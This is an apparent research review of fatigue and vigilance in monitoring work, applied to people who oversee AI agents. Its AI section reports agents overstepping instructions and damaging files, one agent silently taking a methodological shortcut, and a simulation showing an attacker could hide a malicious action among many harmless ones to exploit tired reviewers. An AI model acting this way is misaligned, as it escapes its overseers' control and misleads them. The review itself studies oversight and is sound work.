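When working at an ordinary pace, screeners at the airport caught nearly as many threats later in a session as they did earlier, while volunteers in many vigilance experiments got worse within 15 minutes. Practice and selection probably explain part of the difference. The long-session screeners had done the job for nearly four years on average, and European Commission rules require X-ray operators to pass a standard image test to become certified and again to stay certified. People who can't bear the work may also leave. The analysis included only screeners who had completed at least eight sessions, which narrowed the group a little further.

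Professionals have also learned how often to expect a threat, so the part of the laboratory decline that Craig attributed to expectations should be smaller for them.

Even "continuous" screening includes pauses. The airport's screeners saw about seven images a minute and took 3.6 seconds per decision, so they spent only around 25 seconds of each minute deciding about bags. They could look away briefly during the rest. These gaps may provide some of the benefit of Jenkins's 30-second breaks, which reduced the decline in the laboratory. A caption corrector has fewer of these gaps, especially if each box takes several seconds to read and compare with the speech.

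Screeners also had to decide about every image, and the system notified them when an image had contained a planted threat. About one image in 44 did, or roughly one every six minutes. This gave screeners regular practice at finding threats and the kind of feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. Someone monitoring a reliable AI system without planted errors would get neither, so the screeners' 35 minutes may be too optimistic for that job.

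The option to stop early probably helped too, but it also makes the results look better than they would with a fixed 60-minute turn. Suppose one screener's performance starts to decline after 25 minutes and they leave, while another performs well for the full hour. The data for minute 50 would include only the second screener, so the average hit rate would hold steady even though the first had got worse. Screeners reported ending 129 of the 1,170 long sessions for reasons of their own. An employer who made everyone stay for 60 minutes would lose the protection that stopping early provides.

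### Misses that leave no trace

When a screener misses a real knife, the bag usually goes through and nobody finds out, so the hit rates in both airport studies cover only planted threats. Buser cites research that found a third of planted images looked unrealistic. A tired screener might keep catching the obvious fakes while missing more real threats, and the recorded hit rate would barely change.

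Airports can check real detection by sending people through with real prohibited items. In 1,194 such tests at one European airport, screeners caught 79.5% of the items. Screeners who were better at catching planted threats were also better at catching the real items, so planted threats measure a relevant skill. But the hit rate for planted threats was higher. And with only two or three tests per screener over four years, there were far too few to show whether real detection falls after 20 or 40 minutes.

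The field study recorded how many bags screeners sent for a manual search but not how many of those were harmless, so it has no count of false alarms either. Unlike the laboratory experiment, it can't show whether the drop in hits at a fast pace came from caution or from poorer sensitivity.

The controller study did not measure errors at work. A controller who notices a conflict between two aircraft late may still have time to separate them, so a shift without incident can include several late detections. Similarly, if no errors are reported during a monitor's shift, the AI system may have made none, or the monitor may have missed them.

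## Studies of people overseeing AI systems

In 2026, the AI company Anthropic tested people supervising a coding agent by planting dangerous commands, much as airports test screeners with planted threats. The supervisors caught fewer than one in seven of the commands, and those who had already answered dozens of requests did worse than those who had just started. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring how AI oversight declines within a turn, but the test measured the decline by requests answered instead of minutes worked. No experiment seems to have tracked detection minute by minute in people who watch captions, machine interpreting or a coding agent's actions, so no direct evidence supports any particular turn length for them.

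### One dangerous command per tester

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

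Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when they had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic compared the testers with an automated monitor called "auto mode", which blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length.

If fatigue caused the whole decline and a change of monitor completely reversed it, the hit rate late in a session would more than triple. Monitors would still approve 83 of every 100 dangerous commands, as they did at the start of the session.

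The decline is hard to interpret. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those whose sessions ran past 50 prompts may have clicked faster all along. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them early on and 0.5% later, their sensitivity (d′) would have stayed at about 0.93, and only their readiness to refuse would have changed. The 50-prompt figure also doesn't give a turn length, since 50 prompts take 25 minutes at one every 30 seconds and an hour and 40 minutes at one every two minutes.

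The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want human approval to look bad. Neither point easily explains a gap this wide, but someone with no commercial interest in the result should repeat the test.

A much larger but less controlled data set comes from a browser game. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock, making about 409,000 decisions in over 40,000 runs. They missed a third of the threats, even though a third of the commands were threats and the game had warned them. Misses fell over the first few commands, then rose towards the end of the run, whether the run was short or long. This suggests that time pressure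 caused the rise, because if the number of commands had tired the players, it should have begun at about the same command regardless of the run's length.

The game counted false alarms as well as missed threats. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Some of the others caught every threat by refusing every command, which would be unworkable in a real job.

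### What approval rates reveal

People who approve many requests in a row may stop paying close attention to them, which the software industry calls approval fatigue. The usual evidence is a low refusal rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the August article reports 97%.

Those approval rates are weak evidence of inattention, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor with perfect attention would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That may be true, but people also reject plans because they want a different feature or a simpler design, and a command to list some files gives them nothing to disagree with.

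Users' settings are better evidence that permission prompts wear them down. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of the people using its command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Human review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and a shift schedule can't help someone who has already stopped reviewing.

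People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that newer users interrupted Claude in 5% of exchanges and more experienced users in around 9%. The Decoder reports that the share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically also rose with experience, from about 20% to over 40%. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching and stepping in instead, which could be a sensible way to use their attention. But someone who has turned off approval prompts can only object by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may be refusals that users would previously have made at a prompt. The study includes counts of interventions but not of the errors people missed.

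In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over months as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Unlike people who monitor output in real time, they reviewed the code after the fact and had no deadline. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, requests for changes fell by half, and comments on the code became fewer and shorter. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by humans fell.

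Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust does, because people who approved more also commented less. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because better code needs fewer comments and the agents received updates during the study. Without a measure of defects, it is impossible to tell automation complacency from good judgement. If the cause is complacency, it builds up over dozens of reviews spread across months, so a ten-minute break is unlikely to reset it. The researchers instead suggest rotating reviewers so that none handles too much of the agents' work, but they didn't test this.

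### Careful people who missed the defect

The best evidence on why people miss errors comes from Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had stopped checking on purpose, because the task didn't matter much or the tool had been doing well. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. One said that discovering a citation to an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". Another watched YouTube while the agent worked.

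The researchers then had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second.

They improved as the session went on. They had seen between rounds which of their solutions had failed, but they had also had more practice, so it's unclear from the study whether the feedback caused the improvement. Fatigue may also have hurt their performance, but if so, something else outweighed it.

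In 65 of the 71 attempts, people did some checking beyond what the task required, so idleness wasn't the main problem. In 35 attempts, they tested something that exposed the defect, but in five of those 35 they looked at the evidence and still didn't see what was wrong. Advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent defects than beginners did (57% versus 17%), although each group had only six or seven people.

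In 79% of the cases where people failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Like interpreters, they were poor judges of their own misses. A rule that monitors should hand over when they notice their performance declining would have relieved very few of these participants.

An obvious failure may sharpen attention, but only briefly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 cases when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the difference is unreliable, but a single success could plausibly be enough to restore trust.

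In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a plausible result could mislead even experts. An AI agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

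He had a quicker check for another task, which tracked the flies' legs. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for two lines moving in opposite directions. A monitor could do that in seconds. But if the agent confused two numbering systems and shifted every label by one video frame, the plot would still look right.

### Nineteen minutes in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one operator, whose job was to watch both the road and the automated system and take over if necessary. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

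She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip and was looking in that direction as the car approached the pedestrian. The NTSB found that she looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour, so it was less than 60 feet from the pedestrian when she looked up.

The 19-minute drive was shorter than an interpreter's usual half-hour turn and within the EU's 20-minute limit for baggage screeners, but its length doesn't show how long the operator had been on duty. Still, the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. That fits automation complacency better than the idea that she started out attentive and gradually tired. After many uneventful drives, a person may not be watching attentively even at the start of the next one.

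The investigators also blamed Uber for failings that included poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of the operators and a lack of measures against complacency, according to METRO Magazine. Uber had made the poor oversight worse by removing the second operator from its test cars. After the crash it introduced a safety management system, among other changes.

A colleague in the next seat might have told her to put the phone away, or taken over watching the road. We can't tell from one crash how often a second person would prevent this, and both people could become complacent and stop watching. But the crash suggests that monitoring alone carries risks that limiting the length of turns wouldn't fix.

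### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, asked whether sending more of an agent's actions to a person always makes the system safer. The tired reviewer in this study is simulated. Software gave each of 125 actions a risk score, and anything above a threshold went to the reviewer, whose chance of judging a dangerous action correctly was:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

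Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is right 100% of the time for the first 25 reviews, 60% of the time by the 45th, and 20% of the time from the 65th on.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
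|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, having people review every action is worse than letting the software pass some actions unseen. Turan says this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that researchers still need to study real people to find out how fast this happens. An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among dozens of harmless ones.

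The model has no breaks and no second reviewer. If a fresh person took over after every 25 reviews, the model's reviewers would catch every dangerous action sent to them, and reviewing everything would become the safest policy. This result depends on the assumption that fresh reviewers never make mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, people missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, so a realistic detection rate would start much lower and have less room to fall. The model is more useful as an argument against asking people to approve harmless actions than as an argument for rotation.

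### Is a rota the wrong remedy?

These studies give several reasons to doubt that better shifts are enough. If outputs arrive too fast to read, errors are too rare to expect, or monitors can't recognise them, monitors will still miss errors even when a better rota leaves them well rested.

The simplest problem is speed, because AI systems can produce output faster than people can read it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. According to figures quoted in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), teams that watch for cyberattacks receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds around the clock, and can't deal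 with 67% of them. To keep up, they would need about three times the capacity or a third of the alerts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when agents work together.

Because dangerous commands are rare, a good rota only slightly increases the number that monitors catch. If an agent asked to run 10,000 commands and ten were dangerous, then at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, tired monitors would catch about 0.5 dangerous commands on average, fresh monitors would catch between one and two, and auto mode would catch about nine.

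Sometimes monitors can't tell from the prompt that a command is harmful. In the browser game, players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Nearly two thirds approved it, although the malicious script was visible in the agent's history just above. In some of the reports of damaged files, the prompt gave even less information, showing a routine-looking instruction to run a script but not the script's contents. More sleep doesn't help monitors when the information they need isn't on the screen.

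Better information helps people catch unsafe requests. In the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24% when the display set out the consequences. Their approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. If we treat a refusal as a flag and pool everyone's answers, people who saw the consequences were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones (d′ rose from about 1.26 to 1.77) and readier to refuse (c fell from 0.75 to 0.19). Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around consequences, instead of in a chronological log, may have helped a little more, but the difference could be chance.

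Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give the most developed reply in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that people need better tools, but argue that no interface can fully make up for the fatigue of a long session. They want organisations to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks (including the same task without AI) and divide long or high-stakes oversight into shifts. They point out that these measures don't depend on the monitor's judgement at the time, so they still work when that judgement fails. This is the strongest part of their case, and the evidence of programmers' overconfidence supports it.

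Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, with no experiments of their own. None of the three scheduling proposals appears to have had a test with people overseeing current AI systems:

| Proposal | Test with AI overseers | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | None | Breaks restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, but made no difference to baggage screeners' accuracy over an hour |
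| Rotation between tasks, with and without AI | None | Code reviewers approved more of the agents' work as they gained experience, but nobody tried rotating them |
| Shifts shared among several people | None | Interpreters and air traffic controllers work this way, mostly because of custom and negotiated rules |

When fresh monitors catch only 17% of dangerous commands, improving what they see, or asking them for decisions less often, will probably help more than changing their hours. Hours matter more as those improvements succeed. A monitor who catches, say, 80% when fresh and 60% when tired has a lot to gain from a handover, and a display that explains a command's consequences only helps if the monitor still reads it. An employer can find out which to fix first by planting errors early in a turn, before time on task has had much effect, and checking how many the monitor catches.

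### From watching to judging alerts

Many developers no longer approve each command because an automated monitor does it for them. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Read-only actions, such as opening a file, and edits inside the project run without a check. A fast AI filter screens everything else, and if an action looks suspicious, a slower check assesses whether the user authorised it.

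In tests described by Anthropic, the full system mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. At those rates, if it handled 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, it would raise about 48 alerts, of which eight would be real. Reviewing only the alerts would be a much better job than reviewing every action, because one case in six would be a real problem instead of one in a thousand. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without human review.

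In practice, people see fewer cases than that. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task. It may ask the user, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control goes back to the user. The cases that reach the user are likely to be the awkward ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and only the user can say whether the instruction included that.

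Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. An alert from one session interrupts his work in another, and he has to work out what the agent has done since he last looked. He still reviews each action himself when the work affects other teams. For people who work this way, minutes on duty are a poor measure of workload. The number of alerts and the time each one takes would be more informative.

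A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work monitors will have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's work and 30% of the other's. A company that switched from the second system to the first without adding staff would give each monitor about 30% more to review.

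Judging alerts is tiring in its own way when most of them are false. In the cybersecurity teams that Conklin and colleagues describe, 83% of alerts were false, and people learn to ignore whole categories that have never mattered. The researchers propose software for submarines that would hold back minor alerts when the crew is busy, judging this from signs such as the boat's depth and the number of nearby vessels. Nobody has tested the design, and the researchers recognise that hiding alerts could make the crew complacent. They therefore suggest recording every hidden alert and having the operator review a sample at regular intervals. This would restore some of the monitoring work to operators who now spend most of their time waiting.

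## Stress, burnout and recovery over days and months

A monitor can catch most errors in every turn and still be worn out by the end of the month. The largest study of conference interpreters found that their work was highly stressful, but found no link between physical signs of stress and performance. Content moderators who see distressing material every day report more distress than those who see it weekly. Workers on consecutive night shifts have more accidents with each successive night. Limits on a single turn don't address any of these problems.

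### A day in the booth, measured

AIIC, the conference interpreters' association, commissioned a study of workload and burnout that finished in December 2001, and Jennifer Mackintosh published its executive summary in 2003. According to Troubleterps' *Stress and Burnout* (2016), the notes to an interpreters' podcast, the researchers sent a questionnaire to all of AIIC's permanent members (interpreters with staff jobs) and a representative sample of freelancers. They got 607 replies, a response rate of 41%.

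Another 48 interpreters wore blood pressure and heart rate monitors for 24 hours and gave saliva for cortisol tests. The team also measured the air, light and size of the 47 booths where the interpreters worked.

In the passages quoted in the blog post *interpreter stress* (2013), the interpreters complained most about fast speakers, speeches read from a text, strong accents, too little preparation and uncomfortable booths. They didn't list long turns among their main complaints, perhaps because half-hour turns were already normal. The complaints about the booths were justified, since nearly all the booths had too little fresh air, and more carbon dioxide and higher temperatures than ISO standards allow. Some of the strain may therefore have come from conditions in the booths, which better ventilation would improve more than shorter turns would.

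Korpal reports that interpreters' stress was highest at the microphone and lower when they were helping a colleague. That supports alternating between the two roles, but talking itself raises blood pressure, so part of the difference may not come from mental load. Someone who monitors captions in silence could be under just as much strain with lower blood pressure.

The researchers measured performance by recording two minutes at the beginning and end of a turn, at the start, middle and end of the day. This design can distinguish a turn that is too long from a day that is too long. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of errors at the start of the first turn and 65% at the end of it. If the monitor also catches 80% at the start of the day's last turn, the breaks are working and the turns are too long. If the monitor catches only 65% at that point, shorter turns probably won't be enough.

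The study found no correlation between the bodily measures and performance. This is weak evidence that stress is harmless, since each interpreter supplied only 12 minutes of recordings. If the researchers compared the 48 interpreters with one another, only a correlation of about 0.28 or more would have been statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a modest link. Interpreters may also keep up their quality by working harder, and suffer for it later. Employers therefore can't conclude from steady hit rates that their staff are coping.

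Cooper and Cooper (2019), in *Occupational Stress Among International Interpreters*, a reissue of much older research, found that problems at home caused by the job were among the most important strains on interpreters' mental health. Interpreters were dissatisfied mainly because they felt the work was uncreative and needed little initiative. Monitors have more reason to feel this way, because they mostly watch a machine do the creative part.

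### Fifty minutes of calls for a ten-minute break

Video relay interpreters interpret phone calls between deaf and hearing people. The deaf person signs to the interpreter over video, and the interpreter speaks to the hearing person on the phone and signs the replies. In the United States, the service runs around the clock, and a public fund pays providers by the minute.

Relay interpreters typically have to work for 50 minutes to earn a 10-minute break, according to *Video Relay Service Interpreters' Experiences with Caller Behavior* (Dean, Cerulli and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers have recommended turns of only 10 to 15 minutes for remote simultaneous interpreting. The 50 minutes include some waiting between calls, but CWA's *Speaking of Safety*, a survey of 245 remote interpreters by a union trying to organise them, mentions gaps as short as 7 to 15 seconds. The union has an interest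 in making conditions look bad, but its account is consistent with the companies' financial incentives. The companies receive about $4 to $8 for each connected minute, so a 10-minute break costs them $40 to $80 whenever callers are waiting.

The weekly totals look less extreme. In the survey by Dean and colleagues, the most common working week was 8 to 12 hours, and only 2% of respondents worked more than 40. Someone who works 12 hours a week in this pattern spends at most ten hours on calls. That is close to the maximum for a UN interpreter with seven meetings a week, which is about ten and a half hours at the microphone. A 40-hour week would include up to 33 hours of calls. Relay interpreters may keep their hours short because they can't tolerate more, but many could have other jobs.

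The survey was mainly about callers and had about 350 usable responses. Of those who answered each question, 79% had interpreted sexually explicit conversations, 78% had relayed what they took to be a drug deal, and 69% had been the target of sexual comments. About half had seen or heard someone mistreat a child, an elderly person or another vulnerable person. Interpreters can hand a bad call to a colleague, but companies count transfers against them when they allocate shifts. About two thirds had reported a call to management, and many of them said nothing happened or they never heard the outcome.

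These figures measure how many interpreters have ever had such calls, not how often they get them. One relay company warned the researchers against studying the topic, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But surveys of current staff can also understate the problem. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of having witnessed abuse was 62% for interpreters who were new to the job and 43% for those who had done it for a long time. The chance of ever having witnessed abuse should rise with experience, so perhaps some of those who saw it had left, or the long-serving interpreters had stopped thinking of such scenes as abuse.

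The survey didn't measure burnout, so it can't show how much of relay interpreters' burnout comes from abusive callers and how much from the pace. The interpreters want changes to both. According to the review *Interpreter-mediated interactions between people using a signed respective spoken language across distances*, they have asked for fewer calls, longer breaks, more teamwork and more chances to talk through difficult calls. Offering counselling may not be enough. Dean and colleagues cite a survey of 889 relay interpreters in which 93% had not used the psychologists their employers provided.

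### Moderators who see the worst material every day

Content moderators decide whether posts, images and videos break a platform's rules. They often have 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. Some do work close to live monitoring, and people who check AI output can see the same kinds of material.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderating staff. The high response rate makes the results more trustworthy than those of an open online survey. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, compared with 35% in an earlier survey that anyone could answer anonymously. Neither survey had a comparison group in similar jobs without disturbing content, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the distress comes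 from the work.

The comparison within the company is more informative. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The difference is fairly large, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much scores vary), though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.4 points. They also scored about 0.7 of a standard deviation higher on secondary trauma, meaning harm from exposure to other people's suffering.

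Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but distress scores differed by only 0.2 points between moderators who saw such content weekly or monthly and those who saw it less often. Distress seems to jump with daily exposure rather than rise steadily as exposure becomes more frequent. If so, a few days a week without disturbing material might help more than a small cut in daily exposure.

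Anxiety or depression could also lead people to report more exposure. The survey asked how often people saw content they found distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed will probably find more of it distressing. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some moderators to spend several days a week away from the worst material. The survey did not establish how many hours of exposure are safe.

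There is also little evidence that the company's wellbeing service protected people. Moderators who used it had less secondary trauma, but their distress and general wellbeing were not significantly different. The trauma result was only just significant (p = 0.036), and with three outcomes tested, it could well be due to chance. But people in trouble are more likely to seek help, which would make even a good service look ineffective. Most moderators (61%) said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% said it improved their mental health.

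Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed than those who didn't. Distress may cause some of that worry, but an employer risks little by keeping counselling records from managers.

### A rest break doesn't make a video less disturbing

Someone who corrects captions at a technology conference may be exhausted after two hours without having seen anything upsetting. A moderator who reviews one video of child abuse in a quiet hour may have plenty of attention left but still picture the video at night. The captioner needs rest or a change of task. The moderator needs to see less of this material, to be able to pass cases on without penalty, and to have someone to talk to in confidence. Blurring an image may reduce the shock, but it can make checking harder and more tiring.

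Limiting how long people watch at a time can conflict with limiting how often they see disturbing material. For example, five people might share a stream that needs five hours of watching a day, with disturbing material in every hour. If each person watches for one hour a day, all five see the material daily. If each takes one whole day a week instead, they see it only on that day but have to watch for five hours. The first rota is better for attention. Spence and DeMarco's results give some reason to prefer the second for limiting distress, although their study recorded how often people saw such content, not for how long.

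A compromise would be to have two people alternate on the stream each day. Each would watch for two and a half hours, on two days a week. Better still, software could send the disturbing cases to a separate queue, seen only by people who had agreed to take them. Dean and colleagues recommend something similar for relay calls, because some interpreters said that certain kinds of call didn't bother them.

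Many AI monitors will never have to view disturbing material. Employers whose monitors do shouldn't count that time as a rest from watching, or offer a meditation room to make up for having too few staff.

### When people feel stressed and their cortisol doesn't change

Researchers disagree about what counts as stress. Korpal explains that Hans Selye defined it as a reaction of the body, while Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman defined it as a situation that a person judges to be more than they can cope with. Hormone tests can measure only Selye's kind. Questionnaires are better for measuring the other, and their results may not always agree with those of hormone tests.

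In the 1999 Geneva experiment, remote interpreters reported somewhat more anxiety but had about the same cortisol levels. *A Synthetic Review of Cognitive Load in Distance Interpreting* describes a comparison, based on saliva samples taken four times a day, that found slightly higher cortisol in remote interpreters during working hours. Bodily measures can also disagree with each other. When Ingrid Kurz compared novices with professional interpreters, the novices had faster pulses, but their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) was not significantly different. She studied only five people, so she might have missed a real difference.

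Cortisol is especially hard to interpret over months. It normally rises sharply in the half hour or so after waking, then falls through the day. Stress during a shift can raise it, and some researchers have found a larger morning rise in people with chronic work overload. But Dean and colleagues treat a smaller morning rise as a sign of burnout. A low reading can therefore come from either a relaxed person or an exhausted one.

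Surveys and cortisol tests sometimes agree. Robert Pollard, Robyn Dean and others tested the daily cortisol pattern of sign language interpreters in community work, schools and relay centres. PESP (2025), a report from a group that campaigns on private equity, dates the study to 2021. The relay and school interpreters had the worst results, as they had in earlier surveys. That makes it harder to dismiss the surveys as complaining, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the questionnaires, relay interpreters were more concerned about their lack of control, and school interpreters about whether they were competent enough, so the causes may differ between the two groups.

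For an employer, short anonymous questionnaires are more practical than saliva tests, and they can include questions about the cause of stress. However, people may hide distress from an employer who allocates their shifts, and those who have already quit don't answer. Records of sick leave and resignations help fill that gap, though people also leave for ordinary reasons, as many did at Nuremberg. None of these measures can replace checks for missed errors, since someone may feel fine and perform badly, or the reverse.

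### Nights, long shifts and time to sleep

AI systems run all night, so people may have to monitor them on night shifts. Much of the best evidence on night work comes from records of injuries and accidents. *Shift work, safety and productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) pooled studies of workplaces with three shifts. Compared with the morning shift, it found about 18% more incidents on the afternoon shift and about 30% more on the night shift.

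Successive shifts made things worse, especially at night:

| Shift in a row | Risk on day shifts, compared with the first | Risk on night shifts, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 2% higher | 6% higher |
| Third | 7% higher | 17% higher |
| Fourth | 17% higher | 36% higher |

Folkard and Lombardi (2006) estimated that the risk of injuries and accidents was about 13% higher on 10-hour shifts than on 8-hour shifts, and about 28% higher on 12-hour shifts. Many workers like 12-hour shifts because they get more days off, and employers need only two crews to cover a day instead of three. A team would have to weigh those benefits against fatigue in the last few hours of the shift.

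These percentages don't translate directly into missed errors, because a factory worker who gets hurt at 4 a.m. may have been slow to move a hand, while a monitor has to notice a wrong word. But sleepiness affects attention at least as much as movement, so monitors probably get worse too, even though Drogoul and colleagues found no significant slowing in controllers' average reactions on later shifts.

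Late shifts can also expose relay interpreters to worse material. In the survey by Dean and colleagues, those who worked evenings were the most likely to have received sexual comments. Always assigning evenings to the newest staff would expose them to more of both problems.

Recovery depends mainly on having enough time to sleep. The EU's Working Time Directive gives workers at least 11 hours off in every 24, one hour more than US air traffic controllers get between ordinary shifts. Eight hours of sleep would leave three of those 11 hours for travelling, eating and everything else. The directive also bars night workers from working more than eight hours in any 24 if the job involves "heavy physical or mental strain". National law or agreements decide which jobs qualify, and live monitoring at night could reasonably be one of them.

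### Limits for the day and the week

Interpreters and other workers already have several kinds of limit on top of the length of a turn:

| Period | Existing example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | About 30 minutes for conference interpreters | Decline while working |
| One day | Two sessions of up to three hours for UN freelances, with at least 90 minutes between them | Total load, and work without a proper meal or rest |
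| Between shifts | 11 hours under EU law | Lost sleep |
| One week | Up to seven meetings for UN interpreters in Geneva; an average of 48 working hours under EU law | Fatigue that builds up over several days |

A monitoring team would also need to limit consecutive night shifts. Based on the injury figures, three in a row appears safer than four. Teams that see disturbing material would also need to limit the number of days they are exposed to it.

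Employers who copy the interpreters' half-hour turns can easily overlook the weekly limit that goes with them. Suppose two monitors alternate every 30 minutes through an eight-hour shift, with an hour off for meals. Each watches for three and a half hours a day, or 17 and a half hours in a five-day week, which is about seven hours more than a UN interpreter's weekly maximum at the microphone. The extra hours could be harmless if watching is less tiring than interpreting, but nobody has followed monitors for long enough to find out. To match the interpreters' weekly load, the pair would have to stop after three days or do other work for the rest of the week.

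## Handing over between monitors

Two monitors who cover seven hours in half-hour turns hand over 13 times a day. With 15-minute turns they would hand over 27 times, and each time the outgoing monitor may forget to mention something that has just happened. Interpreters can switch in seconds because the next interpreter has been listening all along. Air traffic controllers often have to brief someone who has just come back from a break, so they follow a written procedure. A team that monitors an AI agent probably needs a quick switch for colleagues who have been watching together and a full briefing for anyone who hasn't.

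### How interpreters switch

Suppose a speaker has been talking for 28 minutes and the active interpreter's turn is nearly over. The support interpreter already has headphones on, has got used to the speaker's accent and has the right document open. They wait for a natural break, such as applause or a change of speaker, because switching mid-sentence makes it easy to lose part of what was said. One of them signals the switch with a nod or a raised hand.

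When the signal comes, the last few seconds of speech have not yet been interpreted. The outgoing interpreter finishes those while the colleague listens to what comes next. Then one microphone goes off and the other comes on.

Shared notes can replace much of a briefing. The support interpreter's written figures and terms stay on the desk after the switch, so both people use the same words. If one says "commission" and the other says "committee", listeners may think the speaker means two different bodies. NAJIT also expects the support interpreter to step in if the active one has a coughing fit. That leaves no time for a briefing, so it works only if the support interpreter has been following closely. The standby interpreters at Nuremberg who complained that they couldn't hear the trial couldn't do this.

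Caption correctors could copy most of this. The outgoing corrector would finish the boxes already on the screen, and the incoming one would take every new box. They would need software that lets two people edit at once and a shared list of the names they had already corrected.

### When the boothmate is in another place

A nod can signal a handover only if the other person sees it. Chmiel et al. review several surveys of interpreters who worked in a different place from their boothmates. In one, by Seresi and Láncos, taking turns, helping a colleague and listening to them were recurring problems. Interpreters often couldn't hear the speaker and their partner at the same time, and some used extra devices to get round this. EU interpreters who tested remote platforms in 2019 said they couldn't interpret well while using the chat.

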